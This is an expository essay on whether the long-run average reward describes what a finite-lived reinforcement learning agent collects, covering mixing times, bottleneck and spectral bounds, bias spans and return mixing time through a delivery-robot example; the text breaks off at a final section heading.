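# Mixing times and the long-run average reward of AI agents: how long before the objective describes what an agent does

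## The long-run average as an objective, and the argument about time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Whoever builds the agent has to choose which function of those rewards it should maximize. One candidate is the long-run average reward, which is what the agent would collect per step if it ran forever. Real agents run for a limited time, such as a shift or the lifetime of a product, and the long-run average may or may not resemble what they collect per step in that time. The mixing time, a quantity from probability theory, is roughly how long a random process runs before its starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be. Whether the long-run average applies only after the mixing time has passed depends on what one wants the average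 for.

### A robot with three states

For example, at each step a delivery robot might be at the depot, on the road, or in the workshop after a breakdown. At the depot, it loads a parcel and sets off. On the road, it can hurry or take care. If it hurries, it has a four-in-five chance of completing the delivery and returning to the depot within the step, and a one-in-five chance of breaking down. If it takes care, it never breaks down, but it has only a one-in-two chance of delivering and returning within the step. Otherwise, it is still on the road when the step ends. In the workshop, a mechanic has a one-in-four chance of finishing the repair in each step. Each delivery earns a reward of 1.

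| State | Action | Chance of depot next | Chance of road next | Chance of workshop next | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | load | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | hurry | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Road | take care | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Workshop | wait | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The table describes a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. This robot has only one real decision, so its two simplest policies are "always hurry" and "always take care", though a policy could also choose between hurrying and taking care at random. Once the policy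 is fixed, no choices remain and the states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose the hurrying robot is at the depot with probability 5/14, on the road with probability 5/14 and in the workshop with probability 4/14. One step later the probabilities are the same. For instance, a fifth of the 5/14 on the road moves to the workshop and three quarters of the workshop's 4/14 stays there, giving 4/14 again. A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that does not change after a step of the chain. The careful robot's stationary distribution is 1/3 at the depot, 2/3 on the road and 0 in the workshop.

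That zero reflects a difference between the two chains. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. All three states form one recurrent class when the robot hurries, but only the depot and the road do when it takes care. The workshop is then transient, so a robot that starts there leaves and never comes back. Both chains are unichain, meaning that they have exactly one recurrent class, possibly alongside transient states. Without the mechanic, a broken robot would stay broken, and the careful policy would have two recurrent classes. The robot's future would then depend on which class it started in.

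### What the ergodic theorem gives

The T-step average is the reward collected in the first T steps divided by T. It is "realised" when it comes from one run and "expected" when one averages it over many runs. The gain of a policy π from a starting state s is the limit of the expected average as the number of steps grows without bound:

$$g^{\pi}(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}\mid s_0=s\right]$$

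The ergodic theorem connects this limit to the stationary distribution. Assume a finite number of states, transition odds that do not change over time, and a single recurrent class. Then, from every starting state, the realised T-step average converges with probability 1 to the expected reward in each state weighted by that state's stationary probability. The expected average converges to the same number:

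$$g^{\pi}=\sum_{s}d_{\pi}(s)\,r_{\pi}(s)$$

Here $d_{\pi}(s)$ is the stationary probability of state s and $r_{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward there. The hurrying robot earns an expected reward of 0.8 on the road, where it spends 5/14 of its time, so its gain is 2/7, or about 0.286. The careful robot's gain is 2/3 times 0.5, or 1/3, so it earns more over a long enough run.

*Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) also requires every policy's chain to be aperiodic, which rules out chains that return to a state only at multiples of some fixed interval longer than one step. This ensures that the distribution over states converges, which is a stronger result than convergence of the average. A robot that finished every trip in exactly one step would be at the depot on every even step, so its distribution would never settle, but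 its average would still converge to 1/2. The assumption of a single recurrent class matters more, because with two classes the limits still exist but there is one for each class, so no single number describes the policy.

The theorem doesn't specify how quickly the average reward approaches the gain. The careful robot's expected 10-step average is 0.311 from the depot and 0.187 from the workshop. By 100 steps the figures are 0.331 and 0.318, both close to the gain of 0.333. If the mechanic's chance of finishing were one in a million per step instead of one in four, every assumption of the theorem would still hold, and the gain would still be exactly 1/3 from every starting state. But a robot that started in the workshop would have a 99.9% chance of delivering nothing in its first thousand steps.

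Mathematicians therefore study the speed of convergence separately. In the standard textbook, *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, Levin and Peres first prove that chains converge to their stationary distributions under mild conditions, then introduce the mixing time to measure that convergence. They explain that researchers classically estimated how fast one fixed chain converges as time goes to infinity. In the newer approach, researchers fix a target distance from the stationary distribution and study how the number of steps needed to reach it grows with the number of states.

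### Why anyone would prefer the average

In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) define the long-run average and three common alternatives for a single run: the total reward up to a fixed step N, the total over an endless run (for rewards that are never negative), and the discounted sum. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the sum $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$ stays finite however long the run. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* that most reinforcement learning research concentrates on discounting.

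The dissent comes from people who work on continuing tasks, where the interaction does not break up into separate attempts. The field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents average reward as the problem setting for such tasks and follows it with a section entitled "Deprecating the Discounted Setting". *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), which Sutton co-wrote, gives the argument in full. Its examples of continuing tasks are routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data centre.

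Their argument starts from the definition of an optimal policy under discounting, which is a policy whose discounted sum from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each state. In large problems, the agent has to use a compact representation, such as a neural network, that can express only some policies, usually not including the optimal one. Among the policies it can express, there may be none that is best from every state. For example, suppose a controller cannot tell two streets apart and must either hurry on both or take care on both. If hurrying gives a higher discounted sum from the first street and taking care gives a higher one from the second, neither policy is better from every state, so the definition does not determine which to choose.

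Ranking policies by discounted value requires weighting the states, and Naik and colleagues consider how to do so. They object that weighting by where the agent starts gives undue importance to the early part of its life, since a long-lived agent may never see those states again. Weighting by the stationary distribution is more sensible, but it ranks policies exactly as the gain does, whatever the value of γ. An agent that starts from the stationary distribution is still distributed that way at every later step, so it expects the gain g each time. Its expected discounted sum is therefore $g(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=g/(1-\gamma)$, which is the gain multiplied by the same positive constant for every policy.

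The remaining option is to push γ towards 1. Any given finite process has a critical discount factor above which the discounted optimum also maximises the gain. Naik and colleagues relate that critical value to the largest mixing time in the process, which nobody knows in advance. In their example of a γ that is too small, a state offers two actions, one giving a reward of 1 immediately and the other a reward of 2 after five steps. The agent waits for the 2 only if γ is large enough. If both actions lead back to the start in five steps, with the 2 arriving on the fifth, the threshold is about 0.84, and an agent with γ at 0.8 gets half the reward it could, indefinitely.

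*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that discounted solutions are sensitive to where the agent starts, and counts this as a fault in continuing tasks. Experiments also give the argument some support. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran five standard algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games modified so that runs did not end on a timer. All five did badly when γ was close to 1, and also when the same constant was added to every reward. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward helped all five algorithms, although their performance still fell somewhat as γ approached 1.

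The philosophical part of the case for the gain seems weaker than the technical part in one respect, because it assumes that the agent runs for a very long time. Ignoring the start states is reasonable for such an agent. But for an agent that starts in a known place and runs for a known time, the early part may be most of the run, and its owner should then want an objective that is sensitive to the start. One can also treat discounting as a way to state a horizon.

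### Which agents have this objective

Few trained agents maximise the gain, and those that do tend to work on problems where the natural goal is a rate. *Directed Information* (2026) trains an agent to find the feedback capacity of a communication channel, which is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit reliably while seeing what the receiver got. The agent's objective is the average reward over an infinite horizon. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, maximise reward per unit of time in a two-state toy problem and in Bitcoin trading on real data, though they concede that the criterion is less popular than discounting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates average reward with continuing tasks and long-running control systems, with many basic statistical questions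 still open.

More agents are evaluated by their long-run average reward than are trained to maximize it. Wan and colleagues trained agents with discounted algorithms, then compared them by reward rate, measured as the average reward over the latest 10,000 steps of runs lasting a few million steps. In tasks where a fall triggers a reset, agents trained on the continuing version scored higher on that version than agents trained on the episodic one. They did so by earning more reward between falls, although they fell more often.

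A commercial agent's objective can cover as little as one step. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it throughout the day, each time to maximise the expected reward of a single suggestion. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi also caution researchers who judge long-lived agents by average reward that this measure is independent of the starting state only if the agent can eventually get from any state that matters to any other. Production systems have irreversible failures and shutdowns, so they may not meet this condition.

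Language-model agents, which search the web, call software tools or write code over many turns, mostly learn from episodes. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a trajectory τ as a task prompt followed by alternating agent outputs and environment responses until the episode ends. The agent receives a single reward R(τ) at the end, and training maximises the expected value of R(τ), without discounting or averaging over time. These "long-horizon" episodes can be fairly short. In one search-agent run that they analysed, 2,048 trajectories contained 16,323 turns, about eight each. *TAPO* (2026) and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) use nearly the same objective, the expected sum of rewards over an episode that typically ends with only a success or failure.

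Even research on "lifelong" language-model agents still divides their experience into episodes. In *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the agent faces a stream of tasks, each with a maximum number of rounds and a reward of 0 or 1, and aims for a high total reward across the stream. *Connect the Dots* (2026) notes that agents with persistent memory are already deployed for long periods, but dedicated training for such use is lacking.

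The long-run average is still relevant to how well such an agent will do over a year of work. If the tasks arrive independently and the agent carries nothing from one to the next, the average per task is just the chance of success. But if the agent edits its own memory, an early mistake can stay in its notes and affect hundreds of later tasks. Its starting state then matters for much the same reason as the robot's does.

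### The argument about time

Against using the gain for any of these agents one can put a short argument.

1. The objective is a limit, the average reward as the number of steps goes to infinity.
2. Every deployment is finite.
3. The limit describes the first T steps only after the chain has mixed.
4. Some policies mix more slowly than any deployment lasts.
5. So under those policies the objective means nothing in deployment.

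The first two steps are beyond dispute, and the slow mechanic shows that the fourth can be true. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is about whether the long-run average fits what happens. Riemer and colleagues come close to this step when they write that computing the average from the stationary distribution is limited by how long the chain must run before reaching that distribution. But their remark is about computing the average, which could fit what happens even if nobody were able to compute it. The conclusion also covers every slowly mixing policy, and the example of one unlucky robot in a workshop gives it some support but is far from enough to establish it.

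"Means nothing" could be any of three complaints, which need separate treatment because one might apply to a policy when another does not.

- **Does the gain describe what one policy collects?** The owner of a single robot wants to know how many parcels to expect by Friday. If the expected T-step average is far from the gain, the gain is a bad forecast.
- **Does the gain rank policies correctly within a given horizon?** Someone choosing between policies needs only the order. Both forecasts could be badly off and the order still right, or the order could be wrong: in the first two steps from the depot the hurrying robot expects 0.8 deliveries and the careful one 0.5, although care has the higher gain.
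- **Can anyone tell from data what the gain is?** An observer has a record of some steps and no table of probabilities. A thousand steps of prompt, trouble-free deliveries are what one expects from a robot that never breaks down, whose gain is 1/2. They are also what one expects from a robot that breaks down once in a million trips and then needs a million steps to mend, and its gain is 1/3.

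## What a mixing time measures

The third step of the argument depends on when a chain counts as having mixed. Most chains approach their stationary distribution without ever reaching it exactly, so defining a mixing time requires choosing a measure of distance between distributions and deciding how small that distance must be.

### Total variation distance

The usual measure is total variation distance. An event here is any set of states, such as "at the depot or on the road". Two distributions μ and ν may give the same event different probabilities, and the total variation distance between them is the largest such difference over all events A:

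$$\|\mu-\nu\|_{TV}=\max_{A}|\mu(A)-\nu(A)|=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}|\mu(s)-\nu(s)|$$

The sum over single states gives the same number because the event with the largest difference consists of exactly those states that are more likely under μ than under ν. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible states. One step after starting at the depot, the careful robot is certain to be on the road. The stationary probability of the road is 2/3, so the distance is then 1/3.

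*Mixing times of Markov Chains*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture notes from 2024 and 2025, illustrates this with card shuffling. One can compare a partly shuffled deck with a perfectly random one by the probability of some event, such as one given card lying above another. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability between the two decks for any event. The notes also show that this distance equals the smallest possible chance that a draw from μ differs from a draw from ν, when the two draws can be linked in any way. At a distance of 1/4, one can pair the robot with a second robot already in its long-run distribution so that the two are in the same state three times out of four.

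### The mixing time of a two-state chain

Let d(t) be the distance between the chain's distribution after t steps and its stationary distribution, for the starting state that makes this distance largest. The mixing time is the first t at which d(t) is at most 1/4.

The simplest case is a chain with two states, A and B, which switches with probability p at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Its stationary distribution is half and half. Suppose it starts in A, and let $a_t$ be the probability that it is in A after t steps. It will be in A one step later if it is there now and stays, or is in B now and switches:

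$$a_{t+1}=(1-p)\,a_t+p\,(1-a_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_{t+1}-\tfrac12=(1-2p)\left(a_t-\tfrac12\right)$$

The excess over 1/2 starts at 1/2 and shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p at every step. As long as p is at most 1/2, this gives

$$d(t)=\tfrac12(1-2p)^t$$

The distance falls to 1/4 when $(1-2p)^t$ falls to 1/2, which takes about $\ln 2/(2p)$ steps for small $p$. A chain that switches once in a hundred steps on average has a mixing time of 35, and one that switches once in a million has a mixing time of about 347,000.

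After those 35 steps, the first of these chains is still in its starting state with probability 0.75, and there is a 70% chance that it has never left. So a chain can count as mixed by the standard definition even when most of its runs have never left their starting state. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, and any other threshold below 1/2 would serve as well, since changing it alters the mixing time by at most a constant factor. Levin and Peres show that after k mixing times the distance is at most $2^{-k}$, so seven mixing times are always enough to bring it below 1%. The two-state chain takes 194 steps to get there, or about five and a half mixing times.

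### What the number depends on

The careful robot gets within 1/4 of its stationary distribution after one step if it starts on the road, two if it starts at the depot, and five if it starts in the workshop. The mixing time is defined by the worst starting state, so it is 5 even if the robot's owner always starts it at the depot and it never enters the workshop. The mixing time can therefore be much longer than the time an agent needs from its actual starting state.

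The mixing time can also overstate how long the things that matter to the owner take to settle, because it covers every event. Suppose the state includes a lamp at the depot that switches on or off with a chance of one in a million per step and has no effect on the robot. The mixing time of the whole chain is then at least 347,000 steps, although the deliveries settle as quickly as before. But covering every event also means that, for any rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward at each step after the mixing time is within 1/4 of the gain.

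A mixing time depends on both the policy and the environment, since together they determine the chain. In the robot's original environment, the mixing time is 6 steps for the hurrying robot and 5 for the careful one. With the slow mechanic, who has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing at each step, the careful robot's mixing time rises to about 1.4 million steps, while the hurrying robot's rises only to 14. The hurrying robot mixes quickly because it soon gets stuck. It breaks down within a few trips and then stays in the workshop, where its stationary distribution puts nearly all the probability. Its gain is about 0.000004, compared with 1/3 for the careful robot, so fast mixing is not a merit in itself.

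### Bounding the mixing time

Mathematicians can calculate the mixing time of a three-state chain by multiplying out the probabilities, but they look for upper and lower bounds when a chain has too many states to list.

One method uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition probabilities. It works best for reversible chains, which in the long run make every move as often as the opposite move. In such a chain, any starting distribution is the stationary distribution plus a number of deviations, each of which shrinks by its own fixed factor at every step. These factors are the eigenvalues other than 1. Let λ be the largest of them in absolute value. The spectral gap is 1 − λ, and its reciprocal is the relaxation time $t_{rel}$. The deviation that shrinks most slowly governs the wait, and Levin and Peres prove that

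$$(t_{rel}-1)\ln 2\;\le\; t_{mix}\;\le\; t_{rel}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4}{\pi_{min}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{min}$ is the smallest stationary probability of any state. The two-state chain with p = 0.01 has a factor of 0.98 and a relaxation time of 50, so its mixing time must lie between 34 and 104. The true value of 35 is near the bottom of that range.

The range widens when there are many states, because $\pi_{min}$ becomes tiny. For example, shuffling 52 cards by repeatedly swapping two cards chosen at random (possibly the same card twice) has a relaxation time of 26. This gives bounds of about 17 and 4,100, while the actual mixing time is roughly 100. For chains that are not reversible, the lower bound still holds but the upper one can fail.

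The diameter of the chain gives another lower bound on the mixing time. Two states are linked if the chain can go from either one to the other in a single step, and the diameter is the number of links between the two states that are furthest apart. Two copies of the chain that start from those two states cannot reach any common state in fewer than half that many steps. Until then their distributions are at distance 1 from each other, so at least one of them is at a distance of at least 1/2 from the stationary distribution. The mixing time is therefore at least half the diameter.

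The third method looks for a region that the chain seldom leaves. For a region S, let Q(S) be the probability that a chain in its stationary distribution is in S now and outside it one step later, and let π(S) be the stationary probability of S. Then Φ(S) = Q(S)/π(S) is the chance per step, in the long run, of leaving the region from inside it. The bottleneck ratio Φ* is the smallest value of Φ(S) among regions that hold at most half the stationary probability, and

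$$t_{mix}\ge\frac{1}{4\,\Phi_*}$$

To prove this, we start the chain from its stationary distribution, so it has that distribution at every later step too. At each step it crosses from S to the outside with probability Q(S), so it crosses at least once in t steps with probability at most tQ(S). Any run that begins in S and is outside after t steps must have crossed. Dividing by π(S) shows that, among runs that begin in S, the share outside after t steps is at most tΦ(S). This share is an average over the starting states in S, so from at least one of them the chain is in S after t steps with probability at least 1 − tΦ(S). The stationary probability of S is at most 1/2, so the probability from that starting state minus the stationary probability is at least 1/2 − tΦ(S), which is more than 1/4 whenever t is less than 1/(4Φ(S)).

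In the two-state chain, S can be either state, and Φ* equals p. With p = 0.01, the bound is 25 steps and the actual mixing time is 35 steps.

A small bottleneck ratio proves that a chain mixes slowly, but a chain can also mix slowly without an especially small ratio. For example, suppose a walker on a circle of 100 places stays put half the time and otherwise moves one place left or right with equal chance. The diameter is 50 and the bottleneck ratio is 1/100, and each gives a lower bound on the mixing time of only 25 steps. The eigenvalues give a lower bound of about 700. No part of the circle is hard to leave, but the walk is slow because the walker has no preferred direction and keeps retracing its steps. For n places, the mixing time grows as n².

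### Fast, polynomial and exponential mixing

The number of states is a poor predictor of the mixing time. Levin and Peres discuss a card shuffle, a walk on two joined grids and a random recolouring of a graph, and the slowest of these to mix has far fewer states than the fastest.

A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. In the standard model of a riffle shuffle, the dealer cuts the deck into two piles of roughly equal size and interleaves them, with every interleaving equally likely. One shuffle has at most 2⁵² outcomes, so four shuffles can reach only a negligible fraction of the orders. The distance from a perfectly random deck then falls quickly:

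| Riffle shuffles | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0000 |
| 5 | 0.9237 |
| 6 | 0.6135 |
| 7 | 0.3341 |
| 8 | 0.1672 |
| 9 | 0.0854 |
| 10 | 0.0429 |
| 11 | 0.0215 |
| 12 | 0.0108 |

The well-known claim that seven shuffles are enough comes from Dave Bayer and Persi Diaconis, whose work the *New York Times* reported in 1990. Seven shuffles leave the distance at 0.334, so reaching the threshold of 1/4 takes eight. The remaining difference can matter in practice. Peter Doyle devised a game of solitaire that a player wins exactly half the time with a random deck, but 80.1% of the time with a new deck after seven shuffles. Levin and Peres treat the right number of shuffles as a matter of opinion, and suggest 11 or 12 for a distance of about 1%, comparable to a casino's advantage. The mixing time grows only as the logarithm of the number of cards.

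Two grids joined at a single point have a mixing time that grows polynomially, the regime named in the title of Riemer and colleagues' paper on continual learning. Each grid has n by n points, and its opposite edges connect (forming a torus), so a walker who leaves on the right comes back on the left. The walker stays put half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbour, and can cross between the grids only through the point they share. If each grid is 100 by 100, there are 19,999 states. The diameter bound is 100 steps, and the bottleneck bound is about 5,000. The mixing time grows on the order of n² log n, slightly faster than the bottleneck bound, because a walker in two dimensions takes about that long to find one particular point.

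Colouring a star graph gives an example of exponential growth in mixing time. A star has one central point linked to many outer points, which are not linked to each other. Linked points must have different colours. At each step, the process picks a random point and gives it a random colour that none of its neighbours has. Suppose there are 50 points and three colours, and the centre is red. Each outer point is then blue or green, and the centre can change colour only when all 49 outer points match. In the long run, they match in about one in 2⁴⁸ of the steps at which the centre is red. If the region S is the set of colourings with a red centre, the bottleneck bound gives a mixing time of at least 7 × 10¹⁵ steps, about four times the number of colourings.

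This chain mixes slowly even though every outer point changes colour regularly. Fewer than 100 well-chosen steps lead from any colouring to any other, so the diameter bound is too weak to show the slow mixing. Adding enough colours makes the chain mix quickly. Levin and Peres prove that if there are more than twice as many colours as the largest number of neighbours of any point, the mixing time is at most of order n log n for n points. For this star, 99 colours would be enough.

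### Finding one particular state

The mixing time can be much shorter than the time an agent needs to find its way around, though people sometimes equate the two. Suppose a chain draws its next state uniformly from n possibilities at each step, regardless of its current state. Its distribution is exactly stationary after one step, so its mixing time is 1. But each step has only a 1/n chance of landing on any given state, so reaching that state takes n steps on average. If one of a million states contains a fault, the chain takes a million steps on average to find it. Visiting every state takes even longer, about n ln n steps.

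Levin and Peres show that if a chain is reversible and stays put at least half the time, its mixing time is at most one step more than twice the longest expected hitting time from one state to another. This bound can fail for chains that aren't reversible. Suppose the walker on a circle of n places still pauses half the time but now prefers to move clockwise. It goes round the circle in a number of steps proportional to n, so it reaches every place fairly soon, but its mixing time is still of order n². After a few laps its position is still roughly predictable, because the randomness in its speed has not yet spread its likely positions over the whole circle.

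### Settling only on average

The robot that finishes every trip in exactly one step alternates between two states. This chain never mixes, because its distance from the half-and-half distribution stays at 1/2, but after two steps the robot has spent exactly half its time in each state.

The Cesàro mixing time, which László Lovász and Peter Winkler introduced in 1998, measures this kind of settling. The chain runs for a random number of steps between 1 and t, all equally likely, rather than for exactly t steps. The Cesàro mixing time is the first t at which the resulting distribution is within 1/4 of the stationary one from every starting state. For the alternating chain it is 2. An expected average reward also depends on a distribution averaged over time, so this version is closer to what the argument about the gain requires.

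Near-alternation causes the same trouble as exact alternation. Peres and Sousi (2013), in *Mixing times are hitting times of large sets*, consider a two-state chain that stays put with a small probability δ and otherwise switches. Its mixing time is of order 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, its distance from stationarity at every step is $\tfrac12(0.98)^t$, the same as for the earlier chain that switches with probability 0.01, so both have a mixing time of 35. But the Cesàro mixing time is 2 for the near-alternating chain and 78 for the one that rarely switches. The 35 steps are how long the near-alternating chain's state depends strongly on whether the step is odd or even, whereas the other chain needs them to become reasonably likely to have moved.

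The hurrying robot has this problem to a mild degree. When nothing breaks, it goes back and forth between depot and road, which keeps its mixing time as high as 6. A standard remedy is to study the lazy version of a chain, which moves at each step only if a coin toss comes up heads. This removes any alternation but roughly doubles every wait. Peres and Sousi prove that a smaller change is enough for reversible chains: averaging the distribution over two successive steps gives a mixing time that matches the lazy chain's up to a constant factor.

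The Cesàro mixing time is at most seven times the ordinary mixing time, but the ordinary mixing time can be longer than the Cesàro time by any factor. For example, the clockwise walker has a Cesàro mixing time of order n, because a few laps cover the circle evenly, but its ordinary mixing time is of order n².

### Reaching any large set

Mixing time is closely related to how long a chain takes to reach large sets of states, but has little to do with how long it takes to find a single state. Peres and Sousi proved that for reversible chains, the mixing time of the lazy version equals, up to constant factors, the longest expected time to hit a set with at least a given share of the stationary probability. The share can be any fixed number below 1/2. Oliveira (2012) independently found essentially the same result for continuous time in *Mixing and hitting times for finite Markov chains*.

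Half of this equivalence is easy to show. Suppose a set holds 40% of the stationary probability. After one mixing time, the chain is in the set with probability at least 40% − 25% = 15%, wherever it started. If it isn't there, it has another chance of at least 15% one mixing time later, so the expected time to reach the set is at most about seven mixing times.

The converse is harder to prove. It says that a chain which quickly reaches every large set also quickly gets close to its stationary distribution. Both proofs construct a rule for stopping the chain so that the state where it stops has exactly the stationary distribution. Peres and Sousi give each state a quota equal to its stationary probability and stop a run at the first state whose quota isn't full, choosing at random whether to stop when only part of the probability fits. Oliveira picks a set at random from a specially built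 nested sequence and stops the chain when it first enters that set. If the chain reaches large sets quickly, the expected time until it stops is short under either rule.

The sets must not be too large, or a random walker may reach them long before it mixes. In an example that Oliveira credits to Peres, a single link joins two groups of n states, and the walker can step between any two states in the same group. A set with more than half the stationary probability has members in both groups, so the walker reaches it within about n steps, but mixing requires crossing the link, which takes about n² steps. The walker must also have some tendency to stay put, since one that almost always alternates between two halves of the state space can reach large sets quickly and still take very long to mix.

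Few policies produce reversible chains. The hurrying robot, for example, goes from the road to the workshop but never straight back. For chains in general, Oliveira shows that the time a chain takes to hit large sets matches a time-averaged form of mixing, and Levin and Peres give the same result for the Cesàro mixing time. The clockwise walker reaches any large part of the circle in on the order of n steps, which matches its Cesàro mixing time, but it takes much longer to mix in the ordinary sense.

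## How long the average takes to settle under one policy

According to the third step of the argument about time, the gain describes the first T steps only after the chain has mixed. For one fixed policy, we can check this by calculating how far the T-step average is from the gain. The difference depends on how much reward the starting state adds or subtracts in total, which is a different quantity from the mixing time.

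### What a starting state is worth

If the careful robot starts in the workshop instead of at the depot, it earns less until the mechanic finishes the repair, then earns at the usual rate. The loss is therefore a fixed number of deliveries, however long the run. The bias of a state s, written h(s), is the total reward above or below the gain that the agent collects over the whole run when it starts in s. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents the bias as a complement to the average reward, which measures only the long-run rate and not what the agent gains or loses on the way to it.

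An equation relates the bias of each state to the biases of the states that can follow it:

$$g+h(s)=r(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,h(s')$$

Here r(s) is the expected reward in s, and P(s′ | s) is the chance that s′ comes next. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the equation's standard name, the Poisson equation. It follows from splitting a run into its first step and the rest. The first step contributes r(s) − g, its expected reward minus the gain, and the rest contributes the bias of whichever state comes next. Adding the same number to every bias leaves the equation true, so the equation determines only the differences between biases. The usual convention is to make the biases average zero under the stationary distribution.

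For the careful robot, g is 1/3. The robot earns nothing at the depot and moves to the road, so the equation becomes 1/3 + h(depot) = h(road), and the road is worth a third of a delivery more than the depot. A repair takes four steps on average, and the robot would otherwise average a third of a delivery per step, so the workshop is worth 4/3 of a delivery less than the depot. With the usual convention, the biases are −2/9 for the depot, 1/9 for the road and −14/9 for the workshop. The span of the bias is its largest value minus its smallest, here 5/3. If the mechanic has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing at each step, the workshop is worth about 333,000 deliveries less than the depot, and the span is also about 333,000.

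### From the bias to the average

The Poisson equation also gives the expected reward in a state as the gain, plus the bias of that state, minus the expected bias of the next one. When we add this up over T steps, the expected bias of each new state appears once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\dots+r_{T-1}\mid s_0=s\right]=Tg+h(s)-\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_T)\mid s_0=s\right]$$

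The difference between two biases is never more than the span, so dividing by T gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\dots+r_{T-1}\mid s_0=s\right]-g\right|\le\frac{\mathrm{span}(h)}{T}$$

For the careful robot starting in the workshop, the shortfall after 100 steps is 14/9 divided by 100, or about 0.016. This is the gap in the first section between the gain of 0.333 and the expected average of 0.318.

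The derivation doesn't use a mixing time. The robot that alternates between depot and road never mixes, but its span is 1/2, so its expected average is always within 1/(2T) of the gain. The mixing time matters because it limits the span. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most three times the mixing time.

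Their proof amounts to comparing two runs of the same policy from different starting states. During the first mixing time the expected rewards of the two runs differ by at most 1 at each step, so the difference adds up to at most one mixing time. After k mixing times, each run's distribution is within $2^{-k}$ of the stationary one, so the expected rewards differ by at most $2\times2^{-k}$ per step. Summing this over all later mixing times gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is two more mixing times. Together the two results give

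$$T\ge\frac{3\,t_{mix}}{\varepsilon}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{the expected average is within }\varepsilon\text{ of the gain}$$

Reducing the error to 0.01 therefore takes at most 300 mixing times. If rewards range from 0 to R instead, the number of steps is R times as large.

As ε shrinks, the time the average needs to settle grows much faster than the time the distribution over states needs. The expected reward at a single step approaches the gain exponentially, so seven more mixing times are enough to cut the bound on its error a hundredfold. The average still includes the early steps, so any surplus or deficit from them stays in the total, and reducing its effect on the average a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many steps.

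Policies with the highest possible gain have another limit on their span. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and let D be the expected number of steps the longest such journey takes by the fastest route. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* notes that an optimal policy's span is at most D, again with rewards between 0 and 1. If one state were worth over D more than another, an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one, forgo at most 1 per step on the way, and end up with more reward than if it had followed the policy. A poor policy can have a far larger span, for example if the agent could leave a bad street immediately but tries to only once in a million steps.

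### Return mixing time

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, defined a policy's ε-return mixing time as the smallest T such that, for every horizon of at least T steps and every starting state, the policy's expected average reward is within ε of its gain, the long-run average. They needed this measure because they wanted to prove that a learning algorithm could do nearly as well as good policies within a reasonable number of steps, and no algorithm can be expected to match a policy's gain sooner than the policy itself does.

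The time the average takes to settle depends on the rewards and the tolerance ε, unlike the ordinary mixing time. By the bounds above, it is at most span/ε, which is at most 3 × mixing time/ε for rewards between 0 and 1. Kearns and Singh give a bound of the same form, but they use a stricter mixing time, after which the probability of each of the N states must be within ε/N of its stationary value.

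The careful robot has a mixing time of 5 steps and a 0.01-return mixing time of 156 steps. The return mixing time is this long mostly because of the workshop. A robot that starts at the depot needs only 23 steps, and one that starts on the road needs 12. An owner who knows where the robot starts can therefore use a much shorter horizon than the return mixing time, as with the ordinary mixing time.

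Kearns and Singh show why such a measure is needed with a chain of two states. The first gives no reward and leads to the second with a small probability Δ at each step. The second gives reward R at every step, and the agent never leaves it. An agent that starts in the first state needs about 1/Δ steps to get any reward, whatever algorithm it runs. If Δ is one in a million and R is 1, the chain mixes in 1.4 million steps, but the expected average reward from the first state takes 100 million to come within 0.01 of the gain. The span is a million, so the bound of span/T is almost exact here.

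### A chain that switches once in a million steps

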